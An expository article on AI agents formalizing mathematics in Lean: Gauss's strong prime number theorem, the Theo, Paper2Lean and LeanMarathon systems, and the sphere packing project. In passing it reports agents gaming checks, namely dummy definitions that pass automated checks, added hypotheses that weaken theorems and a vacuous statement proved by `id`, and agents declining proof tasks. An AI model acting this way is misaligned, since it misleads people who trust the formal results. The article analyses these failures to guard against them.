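On that line |xˢ| is larger than x, so the integral gives no useful estimate. Shifting the line to the left of 1 fixes this. At s = 1 the logarithmic derivative has a pole, a point where it becomes infinite, and crossing the pole produces the main term, x. If the new line has real part 1 − δ, the remaining integral has size about x^(1−δ), so a larger δ gives a smaller error. But each zero of ζ is also a pole of ζ′/ζ, so the line can move only through a region that contains no zeros.

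The exponents in the table come from the width of that region. Suppose that up to height T there are no zeros within A/(log T)^k of the line with real part 1. Ignoring less important factors, the shifted line contributes x · exp(−A log x/(log T)^k), and the part of the integral above height T contributes x/T. We can choose T to balance these two errors, which happens when (log T)^(k+1) is roughly log x. Both are then about x · exp(−c(log x)^(1/(k+1))). The human project had a region with k = 9, which gives the exponent 1/10, while the classical region has k = 1 and gives 1/2.

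The classical region depends on an inequality from school trigonometry: 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)², which is never negative. Applied to each term of the series, with θ = t log n, it yields

3·(−ζ′/ζ)(σ) + 4·Re(−ζ′/ζ)(σ + it) + Re(−ζ′/ζ)(σ + 2it) ≥ 0

for σ > 1. If zeta had a zero at β + it, with β very close to 1, the middle term would be about −4/(σ − β). The first term is only about 3/(σ − 1), so for σ slightly above 1 the total would be negative unless the last term were large. To rule that out, one needs to know that near height t, ζ′/ζ is a sum of terms 1/(s − ρ) over the nearby zeros ρ, plus a remainder no larger than a constant times log t.

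The Borel–Carathéodory theorem bounds this remainder. Dividing ζ by a factor for each nearby zero leaves a function whose logarithm has real part at most a multiple of log t, because ζ grows no faster than a power of t. The theorem uses this to bound the absolute value of the logarithm, and a companion result bounds the logarithm's derivative, which is the remainder.

Mathlib had little of this complex analysis. It had no general theory of integrals along curves, so the human project used only rectangles. Mathlib contains enough to show that a holomorphic function integrates to zero around a rectangle. Cutting a rectangle into nine smaller ones, with a pole inside the middle one, isolates it because the integrals around the other eight are zero.

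### The human project, 2024–2025

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Kontorovich explains why he took up formalization. Proofs in analytic number theory run to scores of pages, and a single wrong sign in the middle can invalidate the result. He wanted software to check the logic of a whole paper the way computer algebra checks a calculation, but Lean's libraries were too small even to state most of the theorems that interested him.

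Kontorovich and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened their project to the public on 31 January 2024 under the name PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, or PNT+. The longer-term target was the Chebotarev density theorem, which a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would need. The introduction to the project's blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And*, describes three routes to the prime number theorem and the expected obstacle in each. For the strong version, the expected obstacle was Hadamard factorization, which expresses a function as a product over all its zeros.

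In *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, Kontorovich recalls reworking the blueprint several times and filling in detail only as each batch of tasks came up. Every few weeks he posted a list of lemmas that were ready to prove. Volunteers claimed them on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, and sent in proofs. He only had to check that each statement was correct.

Volunteers finished the plain prime number theorem on 8 April 2024. Three weeks later, Kontorovich (2024), in *Update*, called the strong version too much of a detour from the Chebotarev density theorem and concentrated on the medium version. He returned to the strong version in February 2025 and asked Shuhao Song to formalize the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which he called a "rate-limiting step". The Borel–Carathéodory theorem works locally, near one point at a time, and so avoids the need for Hadamard factorization.

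Progress was slow because most volunteers had only a few hours at weekends. The Simons Foundation describes a June 2025 workshop in New York where participants spent five eight-hour days closing the remaining goals and Kontorovich added the last step. The forum's *PrimeNumberTheorem+* index lists a thread titled "MediumPNT is Done!" that ended in late July.

### What Gauss did, and what people did

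On 11 September 2025, Math Inc. announced that Gauss had proved the strong version in Lean. A week later, in *Gauss*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented this as completing the challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024. Math Inc.'s description of the code, *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, says that the 25,000 lines contain about 1,100 theorems and definitions and that the work took three weeks.

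Gauss did not start from nothing. The repository's files show roughly how the work divides:

| Part of the proof | In Lean before Gauss | Code in Math Inc.'s repository |
|---|---|---|
| Complex analysis, including Borel–Carathéodory | Key theorems missing | Gauss |
| Logarithmic derivative as a sum over nearby zeros | Missing | Gauss |
| Zero-free region | A narrower region, in PNT+ | Gauss |
| Final step from zeta to the primes, including the contour shift | Done for the medium theorem, in PNT+ | Adapted from PNT+ |

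Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. explained on Zulip that the company changed a few statements in the adapted files to fit the new exponent and used Gauss to repair the proofs. He also said the company had not trained Gauss on PNT+. Gauss therefore mainly contributed the difficult analysis that Kontorovich's volunteers had not reached.

According to Poiroux, people also wrote the blueprint, or plan, for the proof, although a language model had produced some of its informal proofs. The company used "human supervision" to mean rewriting the blueprint's statements and proofs whenever Gauss got stuck. Gauss would report that the Lean statement was wrong, the step was too big, or sometimes the informal statement itself was false. A mathematician then added intermediate lemmas. One lemma, `I_is_antiderivative`, ended up with its own dependency graph. People also checked the critical Lean statements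 by hand.

Adam Topaz, a mathematician who read the blueprint, thought that calling it "high-level" was generous, since most of its lemmas would be unstated steps in an ordinary proof. Poiroux agreed that it was dense, and added that Gauss could manage larger gaps towards the end of the project.

Jason Rute asked what would happen if Gauss formalized 1/2 < 1 using natural numbers, since the resulting lemma would be true but useless. Poiroux replied that errors like this had occurred a few times. Gauss sometimes ignored the faulty lemma in later steps and sometimes used it, and a person had to intervene. The slides from the Topos Institute meeting, by the head of a US government programme that promotes AI for mathematics, list the same human contributions: people checked and corrected translations, and spelled out a proof by hand.

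The three-week figure is limited evidence of autonomy because Math Inc.'s published figures do not include the hours its mathematicians spent on the blueprint. When someone in the thread asked what the project had cost, nobody from the company answered.

### Complaints about the code

Matthew Ballard's first comment on Zulip was about the "monster proof bodies". Very long proofs are slow to compile and hard to repair, and he asked how many terabytes of memory Math Inc. would save if its agents stated their lemmas more abstractly. Others found similar problems:

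- Filippo Nuccio searched the code for Lean's `structure` and `class` keywords, which people use to package related objects and properties, and found none.
- Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them very basic.
- David Renshaw ran an automatic search for shorter proofs. It turned up a duplicated lemma and others that followed trivially from results already in the library.
- Kim Morrison pointed out that one file failed to compile with newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, and called the ability to repair proofs after upgrades indispensable.

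Wrenna Robson, writing two weeks after the announcement, called it "ugly work" whose design made it nearly useless to build on. She blamed training and did not think AI was incapable of better. Another user argued that an agent would write more abstract code if its instructions asked for it. In that thread, Poiroux answered questions about who had done what but did not respond to the criticism of the code's structure.

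None of this casts doubt on the proof, since the kernel ignores style, but it matters to people who want to reuse the code.

Rute also doubted that the method could, at that time, scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs many new definitions. He asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, whether he would mind if Math Inc. finished first. Buzzard answered that he would be "elated". Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude formalized the theorem before Buzzard's project did.

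### The earlier proof in Isabelle

In spring 2024, before Gauss, Shuhao Song and Bowen Yao formally proved the theorem with the classical error term in Isabelle, an older proof assistant (*Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*, 2024). Their theorem is more precise than Gauss's in one respect, because it replaces the unknown constant c with an explicit number. They proved that the error in counting primes is at most a constant times x · exp(−√(log x)/3653).

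Kontorovich had known about this proof since April 2024 and had tried and failed to turn its roughly 5,000 lines back into ordinary mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll also cited it in their Lean paper on the zeta function. Gauss did complete Kontorovich and Tao's challenge, which was to formalize the theorem in Lean, but it did not produce the first formal proof of the theorem.

The Isabelle proof also allows a fairer comparison of speed. Rute warned against comparing Gauss's three weeks with the roughly 18 months of PNT+, whose participants were partly there to learn Lean. According to Kontorovich's slides, Song and Yao's paper gives their formalization time as one month. They had a much larger library of complex analysis, while Gauss had to build part of its own. But Gauss had the PNT+ code for the last step, and its human helpers had a detailed plan. The comparison suggests that in September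 2025 a supervised agent worked about as fast as skilled people with a better library, but wrote several times as many lines.

### What became of the human project

The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025) asked in the thread *Merging with Morph* ("Morph" meant Math Inc.) for a volunteer to bring the result into PNT+. He expected to need only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, perhaps 1,000 lines. Alastair Irving thought the project would need about half of Gauss's code and that tidying so many small lemmas would be thankless. Tao suggested first writing a new blueprint for human readers that would highlight the main intermediate theorems and use Gauss's work for the technical steps.

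Maksym Radziwill noticed that Gauss's repository contained large pieces of the project's medium proof with minor changes, and asked why anyone should tidy a proof that Lean had already accepted. Buzzard replied that new versions of Lean can break existing code, so maintainers spend time every day keeping Mathlib working, and badly written code breaks more often. He later said he was "genuinely scared" of companies proving useful theorems, writing a blog post and leaving others with code nobody could maintain. Irving reported that Math Inc. had switched off most of the linters, the programs that flag poor style and unnecessary hypotheses.

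Radziwill then followed the blueprint to write a new proof of the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which he submitted to PNT+ and Mathlib in October 2025. He also improved the accompanying bound on the derivative from 16MR²/(R − r)³ to 4MR/(R − r)², which is at least 4 times smaller.

By January 2026 the project had moved beyond its original goal. *Personal log* (Tao, 2026) lists a complete proof of the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions (sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …) and partial results on several other topics. When Kontorovich finished one of the project's Erdős problems in February, he estimated that he, Claude and GPT had each written about a third of the proof. Both models had been stuck until he worked through the proof himself.

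Much of the newer work concerns explicit constants. The Isabelle theorem shows why they matter, since its factor exp(−√(log x)/3653) does not fall to 1/e until x has about 5.8 million digits. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes a plan to combine many papers of explicit estimates into one "living spreadsheet" in Lean. According to the project's description, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, this work began moving to a separate repository in August 2026. The description still lists the prime number theorem with the classical error term as an objective.

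Math Inc. later used Gauss for the last stages of the community's sphere-packing proof in dimension 8. Axiom Math built its proof of bounded gaps between primes on Mathlib and PNT+. That choice fits Tao's prediction in the merging discussion that code people had written or reorganized would be a better base for new theorems than raw AI output, at least for the main steps.

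## Turning a research paper into Lean code

People wrote the plan for Gauss's proof of the strong prime number theorem, but several systems from 2026 start from a research paper and write the plan themselves. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, which formalized the main theorems of seven papers. Five are from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two are manuscripts by OpenAI. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a system of that name on 20 optimization papers. *LeanMarathon* formalized seven theorems about Erdős problems from two number theory papers.

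### The agent's loop

The three systems follow roughly the same procedure:

```text
extract the definitions, assumptions and results from the paper
record which of them depend on which

for each item, prerequisites first:
    repeat:
        search Mathlib for concepts to reuse
        draft a Lean statement
    until it compiles and a separate check finds it faithful

for each unproved item:
    repeat:
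        attempt a proof and read Lean's error messages
        if the step is too big, split it into smaller lemmas
        if the statement is wrong, repair it and check it again
    until Lean accepts the proof
```

Each system divides this work among several agents. One drafts a statement, another compares it with the paper, and another writes the proof. A single agent would fill its working memory with failed attempts and error messages. It would also have to judge its own output, and *LeanMarathon* reports that agents are overconfident when judging their own work.

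The systems prove results in different orders. Paper2Lean and LeanMarathon prove the prerequisites first. Theo first proves a theorem assuming its lemmas, then works on the lemmas. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that a lemma can look reasonable but be too weak for its purpose, which shows up only when someone tries to use it.

### One lemma, step by step

Paper2Lean's 20 papers include the one in which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle introduced FISTA, an algorithm for minimizing a sum f + g. Here f is smooth and g is convex but may have corners. From a point y, the algorithm moves to the point p(y) that minimizes

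g(x) + ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ + (L/2)‖x − y‖²

over all x, where L is a positive constant. Lemma 2.2 of the paper characterizes this point. It states that z = p(y) exactly when g has a subgradient γ at z with ∇f(y) + L(z − y) + γ = 0. A subgradient at z is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of g at z and never rises above it.

The extraction agent stores the lemma as a record with a label (`lem_2`), the statement, the paper's short proof and a list of prerequisites, which includes the definition of p(y). That list determines when the system can start on the lemma. A first draft in Lean might look like this, with `d` standing for ∇f(y):

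```lean
variable {E : Type*} [NormedAddCommGroup E] [InnerProductSpace ℝ E]

def IsSubgradient (g : E → ℝ) (z γ : E) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, g z + inner ℝ γ (x - z) ≤ g x

def IsProx (g : E → ℝ) (L : ℝ) (y d z : E) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, g z + inner ℝ d (z - y) + L / 2 * ‖z - y‖ ^ 2
     ≤ g x + inner ℝ d (x - y) + L / 2 * ‖x - y‖ ^ 2

lemma prox_iff (g : E → ℝ) (L : ℝ) (hL : 0 < L) (y d z : E) :
    IsProx g L y d z ↔
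      ∃ γ, IsSubgradient g z γ ∧ d + L • (z - y) + γ = 0 := by
  sorry
```

`E` is any space with an inner product, `inner ℝ a b` is ⟨a, b⟩, and `•` multiplies a vector by a number. An agent should search Mathlib before writing its own definitions, because readers have to check each new one.

Some errors are easy to fix from the compiler's message. For example, if the agent writes `inner d (x - y)`, as older Lean code does, current Mathlib rejects it because the first argument must now be the number system ℝ, not the vector d.

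The proof itself is better in pieces. A useful helper lemma is an identity for the part of the formula that does not involve g. Its value at x equals its value at z plus

⟨d + L(z − y), x − z⟩ + (L/2)‖x − z‖².

If the equation in the lemma holds, then d + L(z − y) = −γ, and the subgradient inequality cancels the inner product. The remaining term, (L/2)‖x − z‖², is never negative, so z is a minimizer.

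For the converse, suppose z is a minimizer and set γ = −d − L(z − y). The agent must show that γ is a subgradient. Comparing z with the nearby point z + t(x − z), where 0 < t ≤ 1, gives

g(z + t(x − z)) ≥ g(z) + t⟨γ, x − z⟩ − (Lt²/2)‖x − z‖².

If g is convex, the left side is at most (1 − t)g(z) + t·g(x), and dividing by t and letting t shrink to 0 finishes the proof. But the draft doesn't assume that g is convex, and the lemma is false without that assumption. On the real line, take g(x) = −x²/2, L = 2 and y = d = 0. The function to minimize is x²/2, so z = 0 and γ has to be 0. But 0 is not a subgradient of g at 0, because g(x) < g(0) for every other x.

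The fix is to add the hypothesis `(hg : ConvexOn ℝ Set.univ g)` and check the statement again. The mistake would be easy to make because, in the extracted records, the convexity of g is part of the definition of the optimization problem, which is not listed as a prerequisite for the lemma. Paper2Lean's extraction agent tries to copy such background assumptions to every result they affect. This seems to have worked here, since human reviewers judged all 20 items from this paper faithful.

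### Repairs that change the theorem

Adding convexity was legitimate because the paper assumes it. But an agent can make almost any theorem easy by adding hypotheses, so the systems restrict such changes. Theo compares the statement before and after each proof attempt and rejects the proof if any character differs. LeanMarathon's proving agent can't edit its assigned statement and can only report a fault, which another agent repairs using the source paper. The proving agent also tests the statement on small or extreme cases before attempting a proof. One such test reduced an estimate to the false inequality 1 ≤ 0.

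Paper2Lean lets the proving stage add assumptions after repeated failures, and Bai and colleagues show that these additions can be justified or unjustified. In one theorem about an iterative method, the agents added the hypothesis that successive steps shrink to zero. The source paper doesn't list this condition in the theorem, but the proof uses it "by hypothesis", so the reviewers accepted it as a recovered assumption.

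They also rejected a change that weakened a theorem. The paper proves that the speed of a certain system with friction never increases and falls faster than 1/t. The Lean theorem was true, but it assumed that the velocity tends to zero, along with several other facts that the paper derives.

One failure was in the formal statement rather than the proof. According to a remark in another paper, a trajectory converges strongly if the function being minimized has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean version assumed the property and concluded the same property, so `id`, the function that returns its input, proved it. The statement passed the automatic faithfulness check even though it did not mention the trajectory.

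Lean's conventions can also require an extra hypothesis. A target in *LeanMarathon* bounds an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge, so the bound held even for divergent series. An agent added the hypothesis that the series converges, which a human reader would take for granted.

### Assuming or proving earlier results

Research papers cite theorems that Mathlib lacks. An agent can prove these theorems, or declare them as axioms and prove only what the paper adds. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that using axioms is acceptable because referees also check a paper's own arguments and generally trust the theorems it cites. Each assumption stays visible in Lean's list of axioms. If someone later formalizes the cited paper, the proved theorem can replace the axiom.

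Theo's results show how much the amount of borrowed material varies:

| Result formalized | Axioms beyond Lean's usual three | Usage at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of a direct-sum conjecture in communication complexity | 0 | $1,697 |
| Quality of the median as a way to choose a shared location | 0 | $1,240 |
| Rounding fractional covers (Pham) | 1, the paper's own Lemma 2.9 | $688 |
| Lower bound for recovering a string of probabilities from damaged copies | 2 | $2,609 |
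| Six moments determine a mixture of two Gaussians | 3 | $4,527 |
| Many unit distances between points in the plane (OpenAI) | 2 | $2,481 |
| Cycle double cover conjecture (OpenAI) | 3 | $438 |

For the disproof in communication complexity, Theo also proved two theorems that the paper cites without proving. The team instructed the agents to first formalize everything the paper proves, and only then try to replace the remaining axioms with proofs.

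The main danger is a misstated axiom, because Lean will accept a proof of anything from a false axiom. Theo's faithfulness check compares each axiom with the cited result, and the team also compared the two axioms for the unit-distance theorem with their sources by hand. But these comparisons would not catch a mistake in the original theorem.

Forbidding axioms can lead agents to write fake definitions instead. LeanMarathon's automatic checks reject axioms. When its team tried the unit-distance theorem, which relies on algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks, the agents represented a number field by a dummy record and filled the key step with placeholder values. This compiled and passed the checks, but the run stalled because the later geometry needed actual number fields. An explicit axiom would have been better, because anyone who lists the proof's axioms would see it.

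Bai and colleagues avoided the dilemma by preparing a library first. They used an earlier system to formalize part of a textbook on convex analysis, then added results from existing projects. The resulting library of shared background, called Foundation, has 48,005 lines. Paper2Lean then had to prove every item without axioms. A shared library works well for a group of papers from one field, and all but one of the 20 papers, the FISTA paper, used at least one Foundation module. It makes less sense for a single paper that needs several unrelated theories.

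### General models and specialist provers

All three systems run on general-purpose coding models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The alternative is a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs. Most of the evidence comes from PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems already stated in Lean, for which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues collected published scores:

| System | Problems solved | Estimated cost per problem |
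|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, at most 10 tool calls | 28 of 672 | Under $1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (specialist) | 47 of 672 | $18 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialist) | 86 of 672 | Under $1 |
| Aleph, using GPT-5.2, about 1,834 tool calls | 500 of 672 | $23 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (trained for Lean, works in a long loop) | 581 of 672 | $168 |
| Aleph, using GPT-5.2, highest budget | 668 of 672 | $68 |

With few attempts, GPT-5 did worse than the specialist models. The systems with high scores all run for a long time, whether they use general or specialist models. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the loop than for general models, but it doesn't separate the loop's effect from the effects of newer models and larger budgets.

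General models are better suited than specialist provers to formalizing papers, because the work includes reading prose, choosing definitions and planning, whereas a specialist prover starts from a finished formal statement. The two can work together. In Theo, for example, a specialist could take over proving lemmas.

Bai and colleagues compared two general models, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on three of their papers. Both proved all 81 items. DeepSeek's model used about 18% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for the statements, but 3.4 times as many for the proofs. Runs that rely on a company's closed model are hard to reproduce because the company can change the model.

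### Results, costs and fair comparisons

| System | Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo | Main theorems of seven papers | All seven, two without extra axioms and one with a gap | $13,681 at list prices; the team paid about $1,200 in subscriptions |
| Paper2Lean | Complete statements and proofs from 20 papers | All compile; reviewers judged 473 items faithful | About 2.2 billion tokens |
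| LeanMarathon | Seven theorems from two papers | All seven without axioms; failed on the unit-distance paper | About $1,070 at list prices |

These numbers can't be compared as success rates because the teams chose their own papers and had different rules about background results. Theo's seven papers contain algorithms that the team left out. Paper2Lean's 20 papers all concern one area of optimization, for which the team had prepared a library.

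Bai and colleagues report that 473 of 494 items, or 95.7%, were faithful. However, their figures for individual papers add up to 497 items, and 494 is the number of Lean files. With 497 items, the rate is 95.2%. Half of the 24 unfaithful items in those figures come from two papers, and thirteen papers have none, so a user can't expect every paper to have a few errors. Four experts judged the items, and two of them examined each paper.

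*LeanMarathon* directly compares its system with Harmonic's Aristotle on the same two papers and target theorems. LeanMarathon proved all the targets. Aristotle worked on one paper for 40 hours and left two placeholders in 751 lines. On a theorem from the other, it ran for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file with no proof.

The inputs were equal, but an earlier version of LeanMarathon had already spent twelve days on the first of these papers and failed, with 26 placeholders left in 12,910 lines. The team then studied the failure and redesigned the system. In the old version, the agent that repaired the plan couldn't see the paper and invented mathematics that wasn't in it. The agents that wrote proofs could also decline a task if they estimated that the proof would exceed a set number of lines, and they often did. The redesign fixed both faults, so the new version had in effect been tuned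 on one of the papers used to test it. The $1,070 excludes the cost of the failed run.

Theo's result on the unit-distance theorem doesn't show that it is more capable than LeanMarathon, because Theo could assume the number theory and LeanMarathon couldn't. Theo and Aleph are more comparable on this theorem, since both rely on the same two axioms. Theo's formalization has 14,831 lines and Aleph's about 33,000, although a shorter formalization isn't necessarily better.

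Cost comparisons need similar care. Theo solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, and its team advertises a cost of about $5 a problem. That is each problem's share of a flat monthly subscription, while competitors' figures are based on metered use or rented hardware. At metered prices, Theo cost about $29 a problem. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also contrast their costs with those of Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, who spent over $100,000 formalizing a textbook. Formalizing papers with Theo cost far less, but the team formalized only selected theorems. A textbook also already supplies the detailed steps that an agent must work out for a research paper.

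### A gap in a published proof

Theo's most interesting result was a formalization it could not complete. Huy Tuan Pham's STOC 2025 paper proves a stronger form of a conjecture by Michel Talagrand about random sets. *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture* (Pham, 2024) is the revised version written for a journal.

Let H be a family of subsets of a finite set X. A cover of H is another family of sets such that every member of H contains at least one of them. Form a random subset of X by including each element independently with probability p, so that it contains a given set of k elements with probability pᵏ. If H has a cover for which these probabilities sum to at most 1/2, then H is called p-small, and the random subset contains a member of H with probability at most 1/2.

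Pham's theorem concerns a family H that is not p-small. If the elements of each member of H are given weights that add up to at least 1, then a random subset of density somewhat higher than p very probably contains almost all the weight of some member. A density of Csp, where C is a constant, is enough to capture all but a fraction 2⁻ˢ of the weight.

The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Call a random set W bad if it captures too little of every member of H.
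2. For each member, choose a smallest possible fragment T, a part of that member which, added to W, makes the combined set satisfy a technical condition called feasibility.
3. Every member contains its fragment, so the fragments cover H. Since H is not p-small, they cost more than 1/2 in total.
4. Show that, averaged over all random sets, the cost of the fragments that belong to bad sets is tiny. Bad sets must then be rare.

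Step 4 needs a counting argument. Suppose W has density q and T has k elements. Replacing W by Z = W ∪ T gains a factor of (p/q)ᵏ, which is very small if q is a large multiple of p. But many different fragments T could give the same Z, and they would cancel the gain. Pham's key lemma prevents this by showing that T always lies inside a set that depends only on Z and isn't much larger than T, so few fragments are possible. In the journal version, the gain exceeds the number of possibilities by a factor of 16ᵏ. The actual proof uses several random sets in succession and a "tower" of fragments, one for each set.

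The key lemma in the conference paper is Lemma 2.6. The proof is that if a fragment had an element outside the permitted set, removing it would leave a smaller tower that is still feasible, contradicting the choice of the smallest tower. According to Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, the feasibility claim relies on an unstated assumption that one set contains another, which is not true in general.

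Their counterexample uses the 13-element set X = {0, 1, …, 12}, and H consists of the triple {0, 1, 2} and the ten one-element sets {3}, …, {12}. With p = 1/16, a cover that contains the empty set has total weight at least 1. Any other cover needs a separate member of weight 1/16 for each one-element set, so its total weight is at least 10/16. Both totals exceed 1/2, so the family is not p-small and the theorem applies to it. A computer enumeration showed that the smallest tower violates the lemma even with a single random set.

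The lemma is false as stated, and the counting step that relies on it fails. Pham's theorem may still be true. Theo assumed the bound that the counting step was supposed to establish and proved everything else from it. Its formalization is therefore conditional on a central step of the paper's argument.

A referee could easily accept the step, because removing an unneeded element to contradict minimality is a standard move, and Pham's journal version explains that earlier proofs in this area use it. In Lean, the agent has to prove each condition behind "still feasible" separately, and one of them has no proof. The agents' instructions also mattered, because they required the agents to follow the paper's own argument unless it was wrong. An agent free to find any proof of the theorem might have bypassed the gap without anyone noticing.

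Pham's journal version restates the key lemma as Lemma 2.7 and proves it differently. The new proof usually moves the extra element to the next fragment instead of deleting it, and it then checks each part of the feasibility condition. Theo's formalization covers the conference paper, so it offers no evidence about the new proof.

LeanMarathon found a smaller gap in one of its number theory papers. Part of that proof chooses an index R at which a sequence aₙ reaches a peak relative to its expected growth. It then uses aₙ ≥ eⁿ throughout a range that can include R. But the choice of R guarantees a lower bound only for the next term, and this case of the proof explicitly allows a_R to be smaller than e^R. Here the agents could repair the argument by adjusting the lemma that selects R to allow for this.

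### Keeping the author in the loop

Many of the questions that stop an agent are about what the author meant. The paper on the median states that a certain bound never decreases, but supports this only with a plot. It also adds cn copies of a point, rounded down, although its results can fail when cn is not a whole number. Theo's team omitted the claim about the bound and added the assumption that cn is a whole number. An author could have confirmed or corrected both decisions in a few minutes. An author could have checked Paper2Lean's added hypotheses just as quickly, since whether they were acceptable depended on what the paper already assumed.

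People took part in the three projects in different ways. Theo's user talks to a coordinating agent and can ask for changes at any time without restarting the work. The expert who worked with it on Pham's paper was a computer scientist with little knowledge of Lean. The published instructions tell the agents to continue alone for 10 to 23 hours, so the user's part need not take much time. In Bai and colleagues' project, reviewers came in at the end to correct statements and rewrite some that were faithful but clumsy. For example, one definition took a gradient and its derivative as separate inputs, so every later theorem had to state that they matched the function. The revised definition computes both from the function with Mathlib's tools.

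LeanMarathon's team fixed the target statements at the start and otherwise left the final runs alone. In an earlier attempt that failed, they intervened twice and correctly identified where the plan had departed from the paper, but too late to save it. This suggests that an author's attention is more useful early on, when the agents choose definitions and divide the proof, than after they have written thousands of lines.

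Patel and colleagues' tool Lea labels a statement "audited" only after a mathematician has reviewed it, so the mathematician decides what counts as finished. The accounts of Theo, Paper2Lean and LeanMarathon don't mention a formalized paper's author taking part. The experts on those projects, like the agents, had to infer the author's intentions from the text.

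## Adding AI-written proofs to a community project: sphere packing

Theo, Paper2Lean and LeanMarathon each worked alone on a finished paper, but many large Lean formalizations are group projects whose volunteers want both a checked theorem and code that others can build on. An AI agent that only has to pass the kernel's checks can finish such a project without producing reusable code, as happened with a sphere packing project in January 2026.

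### How a community project works

A project often starts in private, with a few people writing a blueprint and the main definitions. When strangers can usefully help, the leaders publish the code and volunteers claim lemmas, as they did for the prime number theorem. Sidharth Hariharan, who was about to start a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, opened the sphere packing project to volunteers on 13 June 2025, with a blueprint, a code repository and a dashboard of tasks (Hariharan 2025, *Announcements*). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians' favorite thing about Lean is that it lets them work with people they have never met.

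A volunteer submits work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is added to the shared code. According to Reservoir's *Sphere Packing in Lean*, a pull request to this project must pass automatic checks, get a reviewer's approval and fit the current version of the code. From October 2025, contributors held a weekly "packathon", in person at Carnegie Mellon and on Zoom.

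Results of general interest can then move into Mathlib, which has higher standards. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows no `sorry` in the main version. Anyone may review a change, but it must pass automated tests and get a maintainer's approval. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers who could accept a change and a group of 49 experienced reviewers whose approval alerts the maintainers. About a third of recent pull requests had approval from one of these reviewers before a maintainer approved them.

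### The theorems and the magic function

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. Before 2016, mathematicians knew the answer only in one, two and three dimensions, according to *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022). In March 2016, Viazovska's *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* proved that no packing in eight dimensions is denser than the one based on the E₈ lattice. This lattice consists of the points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and add up to an even number. Its closest points are √2 apart, so the balls have radius √2/2 and fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about a quarter.

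Within days, Viazovska and four colleagues solved dimension 24 as well. De Laat and Vallentin (2016) explain in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing in that dimension, and that no other periodic packing is as dense. It fills π¹²/12! of space, about 0.2%.

Both proofs use a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Take a well-behaved function f on d-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere, and let f̂ be its Fourier transform. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1, and that f̂ is never negative. Then no packing has density greater than

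f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2).

For a packing whose centres form a lattice Λ, the argument is short. Scale the lattice so that its closest points are 1 apart, and let V be the volume of space per lattice point. The Poisson summation formula states that

Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y),

where x runs over Λ and y over a second lattice, its dual. On the left, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right no term is negative, so the sum is at least f̂(0)/V. Hence 1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0), and multiplying by the volume of one ball gives the bound.

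Any such f gives an upper bound on density. A magic function gives a bound equal to the density of a known packing, which proves that the packing is the best possible. Both inequalities in the argument must then be equalities, so f must be zero at every lattice point except 0, and f̂ must be zero at every point of the dual except 0. The E₈ lattice is its own dual, and its nonzero points lie at distances √2, √4, √6 and so on from the origin, so f and f̂ must both be zero at all of these distances. Between them, f must not become positive.

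Controlling both a function and its Fourier transform is hard, so Viazovska built f from two pieces, a and b, that equal their own transforms up to sign (â = a and b̂ = −b). Beyond distance √2, each piece is the product of sin²(π|x|²/2) and an integral of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. The sine factor is zero exactly when |x|² is an even number. The conditions on the signs of f and f̂ then reduce to two inequalities between modular forms.

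### What people had built

The project began after Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange at EPFL, met Viazovska at a talk by Kevin Buzzard in November 2023. *The Sphere Packing Project*, a Lean community post by the maintainers, describes his idea as formalizing the mathematics with Viazovska to learn it from the person who discovered it. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint.

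By January 2026 the code had about 20,000 lines. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe what was in it. People had written the definitions and the main theorem, which looks like this:

```lean
def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density

theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := by
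  sorry
```

Here `⨆` denotes the smallest number that no packing's density exceeds, and the theorem is that in dimension 8 this number equals the density of the E₈ packing. The project defines `SpherePacking`, `density` and `E8Packing` itself, so a reader has to check those definitions to know what the theorem means.

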